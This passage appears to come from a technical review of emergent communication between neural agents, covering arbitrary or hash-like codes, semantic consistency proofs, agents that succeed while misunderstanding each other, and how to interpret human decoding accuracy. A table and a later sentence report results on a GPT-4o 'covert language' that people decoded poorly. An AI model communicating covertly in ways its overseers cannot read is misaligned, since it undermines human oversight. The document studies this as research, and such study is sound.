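Even without an added bias, the networks represented differences in colour much more clearly than differences in size or shape, and the agents' messages mostly described colour. The researchers suggest this may be because the pictures arrive as separate red, green and blue values. People often group objects by shape, so someone who saw a few red cubes with the same message might read it as "cube" when it mainly meant "red".

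Agents sent more balanced messages when their vision network was trained to represent all three attributes well. The average information score rose from 0.68 to 0.74, but success in the game rose only from 95.9% to 96.8%, so the more informative code earned little extra reward. These results come from simple computer-generated scenes, where the researchers knew all the relevant attributes. With photographs, it would be much harder to know which biases to look for.

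### Agents with modern vision networks

More recent agents often use large pre-trained vision networks, but the evidence so far does not support the idea that this makes altered views unnecessary. The agents in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* used DinoV2, which learned from photographs without human labels, and they still did better than chance on noise, about as well as on the difficult Winoground pairs. Both agents received the network's output for the same unaltered pictures, so the study tests whether a modern network is enough by itself, not whether different views would have helped.

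Omoto and Taniguchi also used DinoV2 without altered views, in a game with 128 candidates and eight-symbol messages. Their listener could pick the target out of all 5,000 test photographs about half the time, compared with once in 5,000 attempts by guessing. The messages therefore identified individual pictures quite precisely, as a hash would.

Other results suggest that the code was more than a hash. Omoto and Taniguchi defined visual similarity so strictly that only about 1% of all pairs of photographs met the definition, but 18.5% of pairs whose messages differed by a single edit did. They use the other 81.5% to argue that similar messages don't imply similar pictures, but in an arbitrary hash, pairs with similar messages would meet the definition no more often than random pairs. The agents may simply have preserved some of DinoV2's own similarities, however, and the result does not show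 which features made the pictures similar.

Ochiai and colleagues used modern networks and gave each agent a different view of the same picture. In their captioning game, each agent accepts or rejects its partner's description based on its own view. The agents developed shared sequences of symbols that carried visual information. However, the views differed only mildly. Each crop kept at least 80% of the picture, and some pictures were mirrored, but the colours stayed the same, so a code based on overall colour or brightness could still have worked.

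No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison by Dessì and colleagues with a modern pre-trained network. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* provides the closest evidence, using an older network that had learned from human labels and stayed fixed during the game. When the agents' images were cropped and recoloured separately, the average rank of the target's class improved from 46.3 to 38.1, while accuracy fell from 90% to 48%. Different views can therefore make messages more closely related to class even with a fixed, pre-trained vision network. Researchers have yet to test whether they would also stop agents with DinoV2 from communicating about noise.

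## Why agents can succeed without meaningful symbols

Many of the agents described so far used codes that had little to do with what the pictures showed. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual referential game gives agents no reason to do otherwise. The paper compares this game with a reconstruction task, in which the receiver gets no candidates and has to reproduce the target from the message alone.

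### What semantic consistency requires

The word "dog" applies to many animals, and two dogs usually have more in common than two things picked at random. Ben Zion and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement for meaningful messages. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs given the same message are on average more alike than random inputs. For a sender S that gives input x the message S(x), this means:

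E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂)] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²]

Each input is a list of numbers, and ‖x₁ − x₂‖² is the squared distance between two such lists. The left side is the average for pairs with the same message and the right side the average for all pairs. The formal definition in the paper uses variances instead:

E[Var(X | S(X))] < Var(X)

The left side is now the average variance that remains once we know the message. The two versions agree exactly when all messages are equally common. Otherwise, the first gives more weight to frequent messages.

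The second version is very easy to satisfy. The total variance is the remaining variance plus the variance of the messages' average inputs, so a code fails only if the average input is exactly the same for every message. A code that assigned symbols to 1,000 photographs at random would almost certainly pass, because the averages would differ a little by chance. How far a code beats a random one is therefore more informative than whether it passes.

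### Reconstruction rewards similarity

One of the paper's proofs uses a small example in which the inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6, excluding 0, and there are six messages. The sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. We can compare this code with one in which neighbouring numbers share a message, such as 1 and 2, or −3 and −4.

| | Opposites share a message | Neighbours share a message |
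|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Variance that remains once we know the message | 15.2 | 0.25 |
| Average error in reconstruction | 15.2 | 0.25 |
| Best accuracy with two candidates | 91.7% | 91.7% |

In reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between the receiver's answer and the target, so the best answer to a message is the average of the inputs that share it. If opposites such as −1 and 1 share a message, that average is always 0, and the message doesn't help the receiver. The receiver does better when neighbours share a message, because it can answer 1.5 for both 1 and 2 and is never off by more than 0.5.

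With the best receiver, the average error always equals the remaining variance:

Σ P(m) Var(X | S(X) = m)

This is also the objective of k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into k groups. It repeats two steps:

1. Put each item in the group with the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of its group.

In reconstruction, training the agents resembles k-means clustering. Each message corresponds to a group of inputs, and the receiver's answer to that message is the group's centre. Improving the sender while the receiver stays fixed assigns each input to its nearest centre, and then improving the receiver moves each centre to the mean of its group. The match is exact if there are finitely many messages and finitely many, equally common inputs, and both agents can learn any rule.

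Every optimal solution of the reconstruction task is therefore semantically consistent. The proof assumes that the receiver can give any answer to any message, including an average that is not itself a real input, and that at least one code available to the sender is consistent. The optimal code leaves no more variance than this consistent code, which leaves less than the total.

### A code assigned by lottery

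In the referential game, both codes for the twelve numbers do equally well. The receiver picks the candidate that matches the message. If both candidates match, which happens in one round out of six, it guesses. Ben Zion and colleagues show more generally that any code that uses all available messages equally often is optimal, regardless of what the inputs that share a message have in common. With two candidates, the optimal codes minimise Σ P(m)², the chance that the target and distractor get the same message. The formula for more candidates is longer, but it also depends only on how often the sender uses each message.

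The proof assumes that the sender sees only the target, that the experimenter draws the candidates independently, and that the receiver can learn any rule. Under these assumptions, agents could assign their symbols at random and still communicate well. Suppose we randomly split a large collection of photographs into K equal piles and give each pile a symbol. Both agents know which photograph is in which pile. A perfect receiver's accuracy, by the formula from the first section, is 1 − 1/(2K), which is 95% for ten symbols and 99.5% for 100.

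A person who does not know the piles scores 50% in both cases, because the symbol is as likely to belong to one photograph as to the other. Seeing twenty photographs from a pile would not help them with new ones, since the photographs have nothing in common except that they were randomly drawn for the same pile.

Memorising the symbols would help people with photographs they had seen before. Someone who had memorised the symbols for half the collection would recognise at least one of the two candidates in 75% of the rounds. With ten symbols, they could score 95% in those rounds, because they could rule out a familiar photograph whose symbol didn't match. Guessing in the remaining rounds would bring their overall score to 84%. A human test that reuses photographs from practice could therefore produce a high score for a meaningless code.

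Agents can even earn more reward by assigning symbols at random than by using sensible names. Suppose that half of all photographs show people and nine other kinds of object share the rest equally. A sender that names the ten kinds can succeed in only 86% of rounds, because both candidates show people in a quarter of rounds and the receiver has to guess. If the photographs are instead divided at random into ten equal groups, each with its own symbol, the agents can succeed in 95%.

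If a true lottery assigned symbols to photographs, real agents couldn't learn to play with new photographs, because they would have no rule for working out the symbols. The pixel hash from the previous section avoids this problem because both agents can compute it for any picture. Ben Zion and colleagues also see their result as support for the earlier finding that agents can communicate about noise.

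The calculation does not apply directly to the 2016 game of Lazaridou and colleagues, because the sender in that game sees both photographs. A lottery would work even better there, since if it ranked every photograph, two symbols would always be enough, as with "brighter" and "darker".

Agents may still learn a meaningful code, because one whose messages are equally common gets the same reward as a random one. Which of the two they learn depends on things the proof doesn't cover, such as the networks' architecture.

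### Distractors with other labels

Experimenters can use human labels to choose the distractors. Ben Zion and colleagues analyse a version of the game in which the distractor never has the same label as the target, as in the game Tucker and colleagues used for their maps. With two candidates and equally common labels, the optimal codes minimise

Σ P(m)² − Σ P(m, y)²

where P(m, y) is the chance that an input has label y and gets message m. The first sum again favours equally common messages. The second favours messages whose inputs all have the same label.

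When the target and distractor always have different labels, a sender that names the label reaches 100% with ten labels. A sender that assigns symbols to images at random still reaches 95% with ten symbols and 99.5% with 100, so with 100 symbols the meaningful code is better by only half a percentage point. Optimal codes can also be arbitrary within each label. For example, a sender could have ten symbols for dogs and assign them to dog images at random.

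The paper predicts the opposite effect if all distractors have the target's label. The sender then does best by giving similar things different messages, which should weaken the relation between messages and labels. The caption scores from *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* do not clearly support this prediction, but they are only indirect evidence because captions describe more than the category.

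A third version removes the target from the candidates, and the receiver has to find another input with the same label. This resembles the different-image game of 2016. In this version, optimal codes carry as much information as possible about the label. Assigning symbols to inputs at random would leave the agents at chance level, because the symbol for one photograph of a dog would give the receiver no information about another.

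Labels do not prevent category shortcuts, though. In the invented collection of animals and vehicles, agents that only distinguish green backgrounds from others would find the target 95% of the time when the distractor has the other label. The agents would be right about 90% of the time if the receiver saw a different photograph with the target's label.

### Coloured shapes and handwritten digits

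Ben Zion and colleagues tested their theory on two sets of images. Shapes contains computer-generated pictures of single objects in eight shapes and seven colours, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allows 10,000 messages. Agents trained on the referential game had 40 distractors. For one group trained on MNIST, every distractor showed a different digit from the target.

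All agents then had to find the target among 41 candidates, where random guessing succeeds 2.4% of the time. For the reconstruction agents, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction as the receiver's choice. The table shows averages over five training runs for Shapes and three for MNIST. "Message variance" is the variance that remains once we know the message, and the last column shows the same measure after the researchers shuffled the messages among the images.

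| Images and task | Messages used | Target found | Message variance | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, referential game | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST, referential game | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| MNIST, distractors with other digits | 287 | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 |

As with purity, having many messages improves the message variance score even if the messages are meaningless, so it is fairer to compare each code with its own shuffled version. Reconstruction reduced message variance by 48% on Shapes and 64% on MNIST, compared with 18% and 31% for the ordinary referential game, which agrees with the theory. On Shapes, the reconstruction agents had the more consistent code but were much worse at finding the target.

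The theory was less successful at predicting how many messages the agents would use. More messages make it easier to tell candidates apart, so agents trained on the referential game should have used as many as they could, but they used fewer than the reconstruction agents on both sets of images. They also used their messages poorly. With 252 equally common messages assigned at random, a perfect receiver would find the target about 92% of the time, and with 402 about 95%. The real agents found it 62% and 79% of the time. Ben Zion and colleagues leave explaining this gap to future work, but note that the architecture limits what real agents can learn and that discrete messages are hard to optimise.

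The referential game also produced codes more consistent than shuffled ones, although its objective did not require consistency. One likely reason is that each sender received images through the same fixed network that the researchers used to measure how similar two images were. This network had learned to compress and redraw pictures. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a sender could appear consistent on this measure without being rewarded for consistency.

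Ben Zion and colleagues also define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires similar messages to stand for similar inputs. This is closer to what people relied on when they used neighbouring points to interpret an unlabelled point on Tucker and colleagues' maps. In reconstruction, a sender that responds optimally to its receiver has this property if the receiver's answers change gradually with the message and are much better than any fixed answer. In the referential game, a sender can lack it under the same conditions. The experimental test was inconclusive. On Shapes, groups of similar messages had 4.4% lower variance than shuffled messages after reconstruction and 2.9% lower after the referential game. On MNIST, the reduction was smaller after reconstruction (6.8%) than after the referential game (9.2%).

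### Similar inputs need not be similar things

Semantic consistency depends on distances between inputs, which may have little to do with human concepts. Suppose four photographs show a horse and a lorry, each by day and at dusk. Two numbers represent each photograph: its brightness (8 by day, 2 at dusk) and whether it shows an animal (1) or not (0). The total variance is 9.25. A code with one message for bright pictures and another for dark ones leaves a variance of 0.25 within messages, while a code that separates animals from vehicles leaves 9.

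Both codes are semantically consistent, but the brightness code accounts for 97% of the variance and the animal code for 3%. With two messages, the brightness code is also optimal for reconstruction. The result depends on the scale. If we wrote 10 for an animal instead of 1, the animal code would account for 74% of the variance and become optimal. Reconstruction therefore favors codes that capture whatever varies most in the chosen representation, whether or not people care about it.

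A code can also fail the definition and still be easy to understand. In the example with twelve numbers, the paper's inconsistent code uses the same message for a number and its opposite. The message therefore gives the number without its sign, a rule people could learn at once.

The MNIST results show a milder version of the same mismatch. Agents whose distractors showed other digits developed messages that matched the human digit labels much better than those from the ordinary game. But these messages did worse on the distance measure. Their message variance was higher, and it was only 24% below the shuffled figure, compared with 31% for the ordinary game.

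Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance reflects meaning, and suggest that the outputs of pre-trained networks may be better than pixels for measuring distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) offers some support, reporting that distances between the features of trained vision networks predict people's judgements of visual similarity well, whereas comparing images pixel by pixel ignores how the pixels are related. But two images can look alike to people without showing the same kind of thing.

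Features from a network trained on human labels still differ from human concepts. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They simulated the same choices for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and worked out which properties, or dimensions, best explained each set. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as being related to food. The network had many more dimensions that were visual, such as "round" or "green", or that mixed visual properties with meaning. Four other networks showed a similar pattern.

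A code could thus score as highly consistent by VGG-16's distances because it groups green things together. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) finds a related weakness in newer vision models, which do not adequately represent how human categories nest inside broader ones. Training the models on human similarity judgements reduced the problem. Using distances from a model trained this way would make semantic consistency a better test of human-like meaning, but the same paper notes that people's own representations may vary between individuals and cultures.

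### Agents that succeed while misunderstanding each other

Semantic consistency describes only the sender's code, so the two agents may still interpret a perfectly consistent code differently. Kondylidis and colleagues studied this problem with much simpler agents, which used tables of past rewards instead of neural networks.

The sender observes a state, such as a red or green light, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and opens or closes a switch. In each state, one of the two actions gives both agents a reward of 1 and the other gives them −1. The agents don't know in advance which action is right, and the sender never finds out what the receiver did. They take turns in the two roles and keep separate records for each role.

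Suppose that the switch should be open at red and closed at green. Two agents, A and B, could settle on the following code:

| Sender | Signal for red | Signal for green | What the receiver does | What the sender would do as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | opens at x, closes at y | closes at x, opens at y |
| B | y | x | opens at y, closes at x | closes at y, opens at x |

Every round succeeds, but each agent would respond to its own signals with the wrong action. Kondylidis and colleagues detect this by checking whether the sender, given the same signal, would have chosen the receiver's action. If so, they say that the sender's intent was met. A successful misunderstanding is a round in which both agents earn the reward although the sender's intent was not met. (In the published tables, the shares for the two outcomes add up to 100% even early in training, when some rounds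 failed. The second share is therefore a reliable count only once the agents always succeed.)

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, they either added a new agent or let agents play with partners they had not met, then continued for another 10,000 rounds.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Reward after the change | Intent met after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
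| Two agents, then a third joins | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all playing together, then a fourth joins | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, two of whom meet only after the change | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 | 69% |

With two agents, A and B, the sender's intent was almost always met in about 40% of the repetitions and almost never in another 40%. This is roughly what we would expect if A's code for B and B's code for A developed independently. Two signals can be assigned to two states in only two ways, so independent codes would agree half the time by chance. A third agent could be added successfully only in the repetitions where the codes agreed.

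A third agent from the start prevents the problem because each agent uses the same record to interpret signals from every sender. If B has to understand both A and C, then A and C must use the same signals. C has to understand A and B, so those two must also use the same signals. Since A understands B, it also understands its own signals. This reasoning fails if A and C never play each other, because A then receives signals only from B, whose signals may differ from A's. Four agents in two groups that only played across groups had the same problem in about half the repetitions.

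Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared interpretation is guaranteed only when there are at least three agents that can all interact with each other. Two agents often reached a shared interpretation by chance. The researchers report that the conditions also held with unequal rewards and with three states and three actions.

They believe that nobody had studied such coordination before, but earlier work with neural networks examined something similar. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, showed two agents different halves of an image and had them choose among ten captions after exchanging messages. The agents succeeded together, but each fell to the chance level of 10% when paired with a copy of itself. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019),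 in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, also found that two agents with interchangeable roles used different codes depending on their role. These networks may have been less likely to settle on a single code than Kondylidis and colleagues' agents because they had many more possible codes. Even ten signals for ten states allow more than three million assignments.

Adding a third agent can expose only disagreements within the group about states that come up in the game. Three networks could all use symbol 7 for green backgrounds and communicate perfectly, and a fourth network trained on the same pictures could join without any disagreement. Kondylidis and colleagues propose including people in such populations. Someone who read symbol 7 as "animal" would disagree with all three networks, but would notice only if the game included items that distinguish the two meanings, such as an animal without a green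 background.

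## How much a given accuracy shows

People found the sender's target in 68% of trials when Lazaridou and colleagues gave them nouns, and in 70% when Tucker and colleagues gave them maps. Guessing would have been right half the time, and a very rough idea of what a symbol means could account for the rest, so these accuracies don't show that people understood about two thirds of what the agents communicated.

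### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the others. If chance level is c, their accuracy p is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

According to this model, an accuracy of 68% with two candidates means that people knew the answer in 36% of trials, and 70% means that they knew it in 40%.

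The model treats knowledge as all or nothing. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* calls this a high-threshold model, in which people either process a stimulus and always answer correctly, or fail to process it and guess. Signal detection theory, a more popular approach, assumes that evidence comes in degrees. In the noun experiment, both pictures might seem somewhat related to "dolphin", and people would choose the one that seems more so. If the target's average advantage were two thirds of the standard deviation in how related a picture seems, people would also score 68%, but they would not simply know the answer on any trial.

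The correction is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of candidates. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring objects make a target harder to recognise, uses it this way. The paper notes that calling the result a "true" rate makes sense for yes/no questions but not for identification tasks such as choosing a picture. So 36% means that people were 36% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, not necessarily that they understood 36% of the trials.

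### Information per trial

It is harder to pick the right picture out of ten than out of two, and a correct choice reveals more about the target. We can measure this in bits. If all N candidates are equally likely to be the target, and a person is right with probability P and spreads their errors evenly over the other candidates, each choice provides this much information:

I = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

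*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* divides this formula by the time per choice for a device that lets people select one of ten targets with their brain activity. Perfect accuracy gives 1 bit per choice with two candidates and 3.32 bits with ten.

| What people read | Candidates | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns (Lazaridou and colleagues) | 2 | 68% | 36% | 0.10 |
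| Maps (Tucker and colleagues) | 2 | 70% | 40% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o's covert language (Carmeli and colleagues) | 10 | 31% | 23% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's efficient language (Carmeli and colleagues) | 10 | 43% | 37% | 0.53 |
| Invented example | 10 | 70% | 67% | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o's ordinary language (Carmeli and colleagues) | 10 | 85% | 83% | 2.24 |

An accuracy of 70% provides more than twelve times as much information with ten candidates as with two. Even people's 31% accuracy on the covert language provides about twice as much as either two-candidate result. The correction for guessing doesn't show this difference, because it gives almost the same value for the nouns and the efficient language.

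With ten candidates, the formula gives the smallest amount of information compatible with the accuracy, but people may convey much more if their errors follow a pattern. For example, if five of the ten candidates are animals, someone who knows only that a symbol relates to animals will be right 20% of the time. The formula gives 0.06 bits, but their choice always narrows the candidates to five, which conveys one bit.

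To detect this, researchers have to record which wrong candidates people chose, over enough trials to see a pattern. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) describes how difficult this can be with devices that let people spell by brain activity. For a device with 36 options, a full table of intended and actual choices has 1,296 entries, but the reviewed studies measured performance from an average of 30 selections. Of 72 papers, 38 reported only accuracy, although Thompson and colleagues point out that the number of options biases it. With two candidates, only one wrong choice is possible, so this kind of knowledge cannot be hidden in the errors.

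### What one coarse distinction is worth

Suppose that a symbol reveals only which group the target belongs to, such as animals or vehicles, and that a person understands this perfectly. The experimenter draws two pictures at random. If they belong to different groups, the person picks the target. If they belong to the same group, the person has to guess. Where q is each group's share of the pictures, the chance that both come from the same group is Σq², so the expected accuracy is:

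1 − ½Σq²

With k equal groups, this is the earlier ceiling of 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two groups. The ceiling is lower when the groups are unequal. If one group contains 76% of the pictures and the other 24%, always knowing the group gives 68% accuracy.

Researchers who try to work out from brain scans what someone is looking at face the same problem. Their decoder predicts features of the picture, and a common test counts how often these are closer to the true picture than to another one. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) derives the benchmark for equal groups and warns that an above-chance score on this test can be misleading. The researchers sorted a widely used collection of photographs into 40 clusters, such as skiing, and trained decoders without the pictures from one cluster. When they tested a decoder on the missing cluster, it often assigned none of the pictures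 to the right cluster, yet it still tended to beat chance when choosing between two candidate pictures. If the 40 clusters were equally large, a decoder that recognised only a picture's cluster could score almost 99% on the two-picture test.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, add a correction for small tests, in which the distractor is always a different picture from the target. With twelve pictures in two equal groups, only five of the eleven possible distractors come from the target's group, so the benchmark rises from 75% to 77.3%. They also show how to work backwards from an observed accuracy. If a person has no knowledge of differences within groups, they must be right on pairs from different groups with probability

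r = (p − ½s)/(1 − s)

where s is the chance that both pictures come from the same group. For an accuracy of 68% and two equal groups, r is 86%. People could therefore have scored 68% in the noun experiment by using a single coarse distinction, such as indoors or outdoors, and using it imperfectly.

This calculation assumes a share of rounds in which both pictures came from the same group. Lazaridou and colleagues don't report that share for their experiment. They drew the original pairs at random, but then picked about three rounds per symbol, which may have changed it. The calculation also assumes that the symbol describes only the target, whereas this sender saw both pictures and could have compared them. If the sender used "dolphin" for the more watery picture and people chose on the same basis, they could have scored 100%, even when both pictures showed water. A crude shared feature could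 therefore achieve more than 75% with a sender like this one.

In the map experiment, every pair had one animal and one vehicle, so s is 0 and the benchmark is 100%, assuming that the map separates the two groups clearly and people notice. People scored 70%, well below what they could have scored by using this distinction alone. The score is no evidence that they understood any finer distinction, because no trial required one.

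Tests with ten candidates are much more demanding. By the earlier formula for K equally common codes, a person who knew only which of two equal groups the target belonged to would score 20%. Scoring 31% would require distinguishing about three groups, and scoring 43% about five. An accuracy of 85% would require about 27 groups with ten candidates, but only three or four with two. These figures assume that the experimenter draws the candidates independently, which may not be true of the flags that Carmeli and colleagues used. Still, the figures suggest that people extracted finer distinctions from GPT-4o's messages than the noun and map results require, although their accuracy was lower for both invented languages.

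Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing distractors from the target's own category, to test whether a decoder has captured anything beyond the category. They also ask researchers to report how many candidates there were, how they chose the distractors and what share of the distractors came from the target's category. Without these details, we cannot calculate the benchmark to compare an accuracy against.

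### What an average can hide

An average of 68% over the 298 pairs in the noun experiment could have come about in quite different ways. Each pair got ten answers, so we can work out how many pairs should have produced ten identical answers under each explanation:

| How people reached 68% | All ten chose the target | All ten chose the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| They had a 68% chance of success on every pair | 6 pairs | 0 pairs |
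| They knew the answer for 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest | 107 pairs | 0 pairs |
| They always agreed, but on the wrong picture for 32% of the pairs | 203 pairs | 95 pairs |

These explanations have different implications for shared meaning. If the second is right, some symbols are perfectly readable and others not at all. If the third is right, people had a clear idea of what every word referred to, but that idea conflicted with the sender's use in almost a third of the pairs. Lazaridou and colleagues had the data to distinguish the explanations but report only the average and two examples. All ten people chose the sea for "dolphin", which could have happened under any of the three.

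The answers also aren't independent. Ten people who see the same pair will often make the same choice for the same reason, for example because the sea is an obvious match for "dolphin". If all 2,980 answers were independent, the standard error of the 68% would be 0.9 percentage points. If people always agreed about a pair, there would be only 298 independent observations, and the standard error would be 2.7 points. If the results for the three pairs with the same word also always agreed, the standard error would be 4.7 points. Even then, 68% would be almost four standard errors above chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

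However, all these answers concern one trained sender. Asking more people about it would make the estimate for that sender more precise, but we would learn little about how well people could read another sender's symbols.

In the map experiment, accuracy for the five pairs of agents was 49%, 76%, 70%, 79% and 74%. Tucker and colleagues give a standard error of 5 points for the average, which matches the variation between the pairs. Treating the roughly 1,500 answers about these agents as independent would give a standard error of only 1.2 points. With just five pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 55% to 84%. People probably do better than chance with agents trained this way, but we don't know by how much.

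The comparison with the map based on English text treats every answer as independent, although people judged only six maps, five from agents and one from the language model. The difference between 70% and 66% is smaller than the standard error between pairs of agents, so the reported p-value of 0.073 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The much lower p-value reported without the failed pair of agents also assumes that answers are independent.

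### Comparing explanations with Bayes' rule

To find out what an accuracy implies about two rival explanations, A and B, we have to ask how likely each would have made the result. Bayes' rule says:

odds of A over B after the result = odds before × P(result if A)/P(result if B)

An experimenter might test people on symbol 7, which they read as "animal", using only pictures of animals in meadows and vehicles on roads. For these pictures, a sender with the concept "animal" would emit the same symbols as one that responds to green, so people would give the same answers and make the same occasional mistakes. If they are right in 90 of 100 trials, that result was equally likely under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who thought the shortcut was three times as likely as the concept before the experiment should still think so afterwards, even after ten thousand more trials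 with such pictures.

A few atypical pictures may not help much if researchers look only at average accuracy. In the full invented collection, green backgrounds mislead people in 5% of trials, so a sender using the shortcut would produce 95% accuracy and a sender with the concept 100%, as long as people make no other mistakes. But people do make mistakes, so 95% accuracy could also mean that the sender has the concept and people err in 5% of trials. We would need to measure their error rate in a separate test to tell which explanation is right.

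We can't calculate the ratio for the real 68%, because nobody has worked out what accuracy to expect if the sender had learned "dolphin" or if it had learned "a lot of water". Both explanations could easily fit 68%, so the figure gives us little reason to prefer one to the other.

### An arbitrary code would leave people at chance

Accuracy is much more informative about whether the code is arbitrary. If agents had assigned their symbols at random, people who didn't know the assignment would score 50%, however well the agents understood each other. If people answer 68 of 100 independent trials correctly, that result is about 750 times as likely under an explanation that predicts 68% accuracy as under guessing. Each trial provides 0.096 bits of evidence, so 100 trials provide 9.6 bits, and each bit doubles the odds against guessing.

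Above-chance human decoding is worth taking seriously because agents could use a huge number of codes, most of which would make no sense to us. For example, there are 92,378 ways to split twenty photographs into two groups of ten, and only one separates ten animals from ten vehicles. The reward in an ordinary referential game does not favour that split over the others, so an above-chance score shows that something has pushed the code towards distinctions that people also make.

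Accuracy far above chance also makes a shared concept more likely, even if it can't distinguish a concept from a shortcut. Suppose we initially assign a probability of 80% to an arbitrary code, 15% to a shortcut and 5% to a shared concept. The result practically rules out the arbitrary code. If the result were equally likely under the other two explanations, their probabilities would rise to 75% and 25%. The shared concept would be five times as likely as before, but the shortcut would still be three times as likely as the concept.

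The variety of the symbols strengthens the case further. An accidental link between dolphins and water could explain one word, but the noun experiment covered 100 words, and most of the pictures did not show the objects they named. To succeed with many of these words, the sender and the people must have associated similar things with them. Even a separate shortcut for each word would require them to agree considerably about which things tend to go together, such as fences and land. The result therefore suggests that the agreement went beyond a single accident of the dataset, although we would need accuracies for individual words to know how far. It does not show that the game produced these associations, because the sender could have learned them from human labels.

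People failed with one of the five maps, which also shows that such a test doesn't automatically produce high scores, as it might if, for instance, the photographs gave away the answer.

### Why people may fail to decode a concept they share

Low accuracy is also ambiguous. People scored only 66% with the map that Tucker and colleagues made from English text, or 32% after correcting for guesses. The positions on this map came from human language, so the low score is unlikely to mean that its concepts are foreign to people. The researchers had to reduce the language model's output to two dimensions, which may have lost much of the meaning. People also had to interpret an unfamiliar kind of diagram. They earned three cents per answer and spent about a minute on each.

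People may also choose wrongly because they misidentify a picture, even if they understand the symbol. CIFAR-10 photographs are very small, and when Tucker and colleagues asked people to describe some of them for another experiment, one person called a horse an ostrich. Such mistakes probably matter less when the choice is between an animal and a vehicle, but they could lower scores considerably in a test with finer distinctions.

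Sometimes a symbol does not contain enough information to identify the target. Suppose a sender that sees only the target has just two symbols, one for animals and one for vehicles, and the pairs are random. A person who shares both concepts completely will still score only 75%. That is the best possible score, though a critic could attribute it to a very coarse understanding. To tell whether people missed something, we have to compare them with the trained receiver on the same trials. In the noun experiment the receiver was right on every selected trial, so the symbols did contain enough information, at least for a receiver that had practised for thousands of rounds.

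People had no practice and no examples of how the sender used each word, and they didn't know whether the sender was naming objects, describing scenes or comparing pictures. Such information can make a large difference. One copy of GPT-4o decoded another's covert language almost perfectly with the vocabulary but only about half the time without it, although the two copies presumably had the same concepts.

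### A higher score for an "opaque" code

Researchers don't agree on how high a score has to be before a code counts as understandable. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) trained two agents to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. Each agent could see the treasure but not its partner, and sent one of four symbols at each step. Zhang used a classifier, not a person, to infer an agent's situation from its symbols. The classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and Zhang describes the code as "task-relevant but opaque".

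Corrected for guessing, 58% becomes 44%, higher than the corrected scores for the nouns and the maps. If the errors were evenly spread, each symbol provided about 0.35 bits of information, roughly three times as much as people's choices did in those experiments. Yet Tucker and colleagues present their result as a success for human understanding.

The difference lies partly in what the researchers compared their scores with. Zhang had a second group of agents use a fixed rule to turn the direction of the treasure into a symbol, and the classifier decoded this rule with 100% accuracy, which makes 58% look poor. Lazaridou and colleagues compared people with guessing, which makes 68% look good. Tucker and colleagues' 70% also looks good because they compared it with the 66% that people scored with the map based on English text.

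The classifier's task also differed from that of the human participants. It learned from examples which symbols went with which situations, so its score indicates how much information the symbols contain about those situations. A code could be completely unreadable to a newcomer and still score 100%, since a trained classifier would not care if somebody swapped the symbols for "up" and "down" throughout. Conversely, the 58% may say more about how often the agents used each symbol than about strange meanings. Two of the four symbols made up 77% of all messages. If the four situations were equally common, as the chance level implies, no classifier that saw one symbol at a time could have scored more than 73%. (The preprint also gives the code's entropy as 2.6 bits, although four symbols can have at most 2. Perhaps this figure combines the symbols of both agents.)

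Zhang also argues that the symbols have meaning for the agents. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a language needs a public standard for using words correctly, and Zhang believes that the shared reward provides one, because miscommunication lowers the agents' reward. But the agents in Kondylidis and colleagues' study earned full reward while misinterpreting each other, so reward is at best an incomplete standard.

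### Quine and the limits of translation

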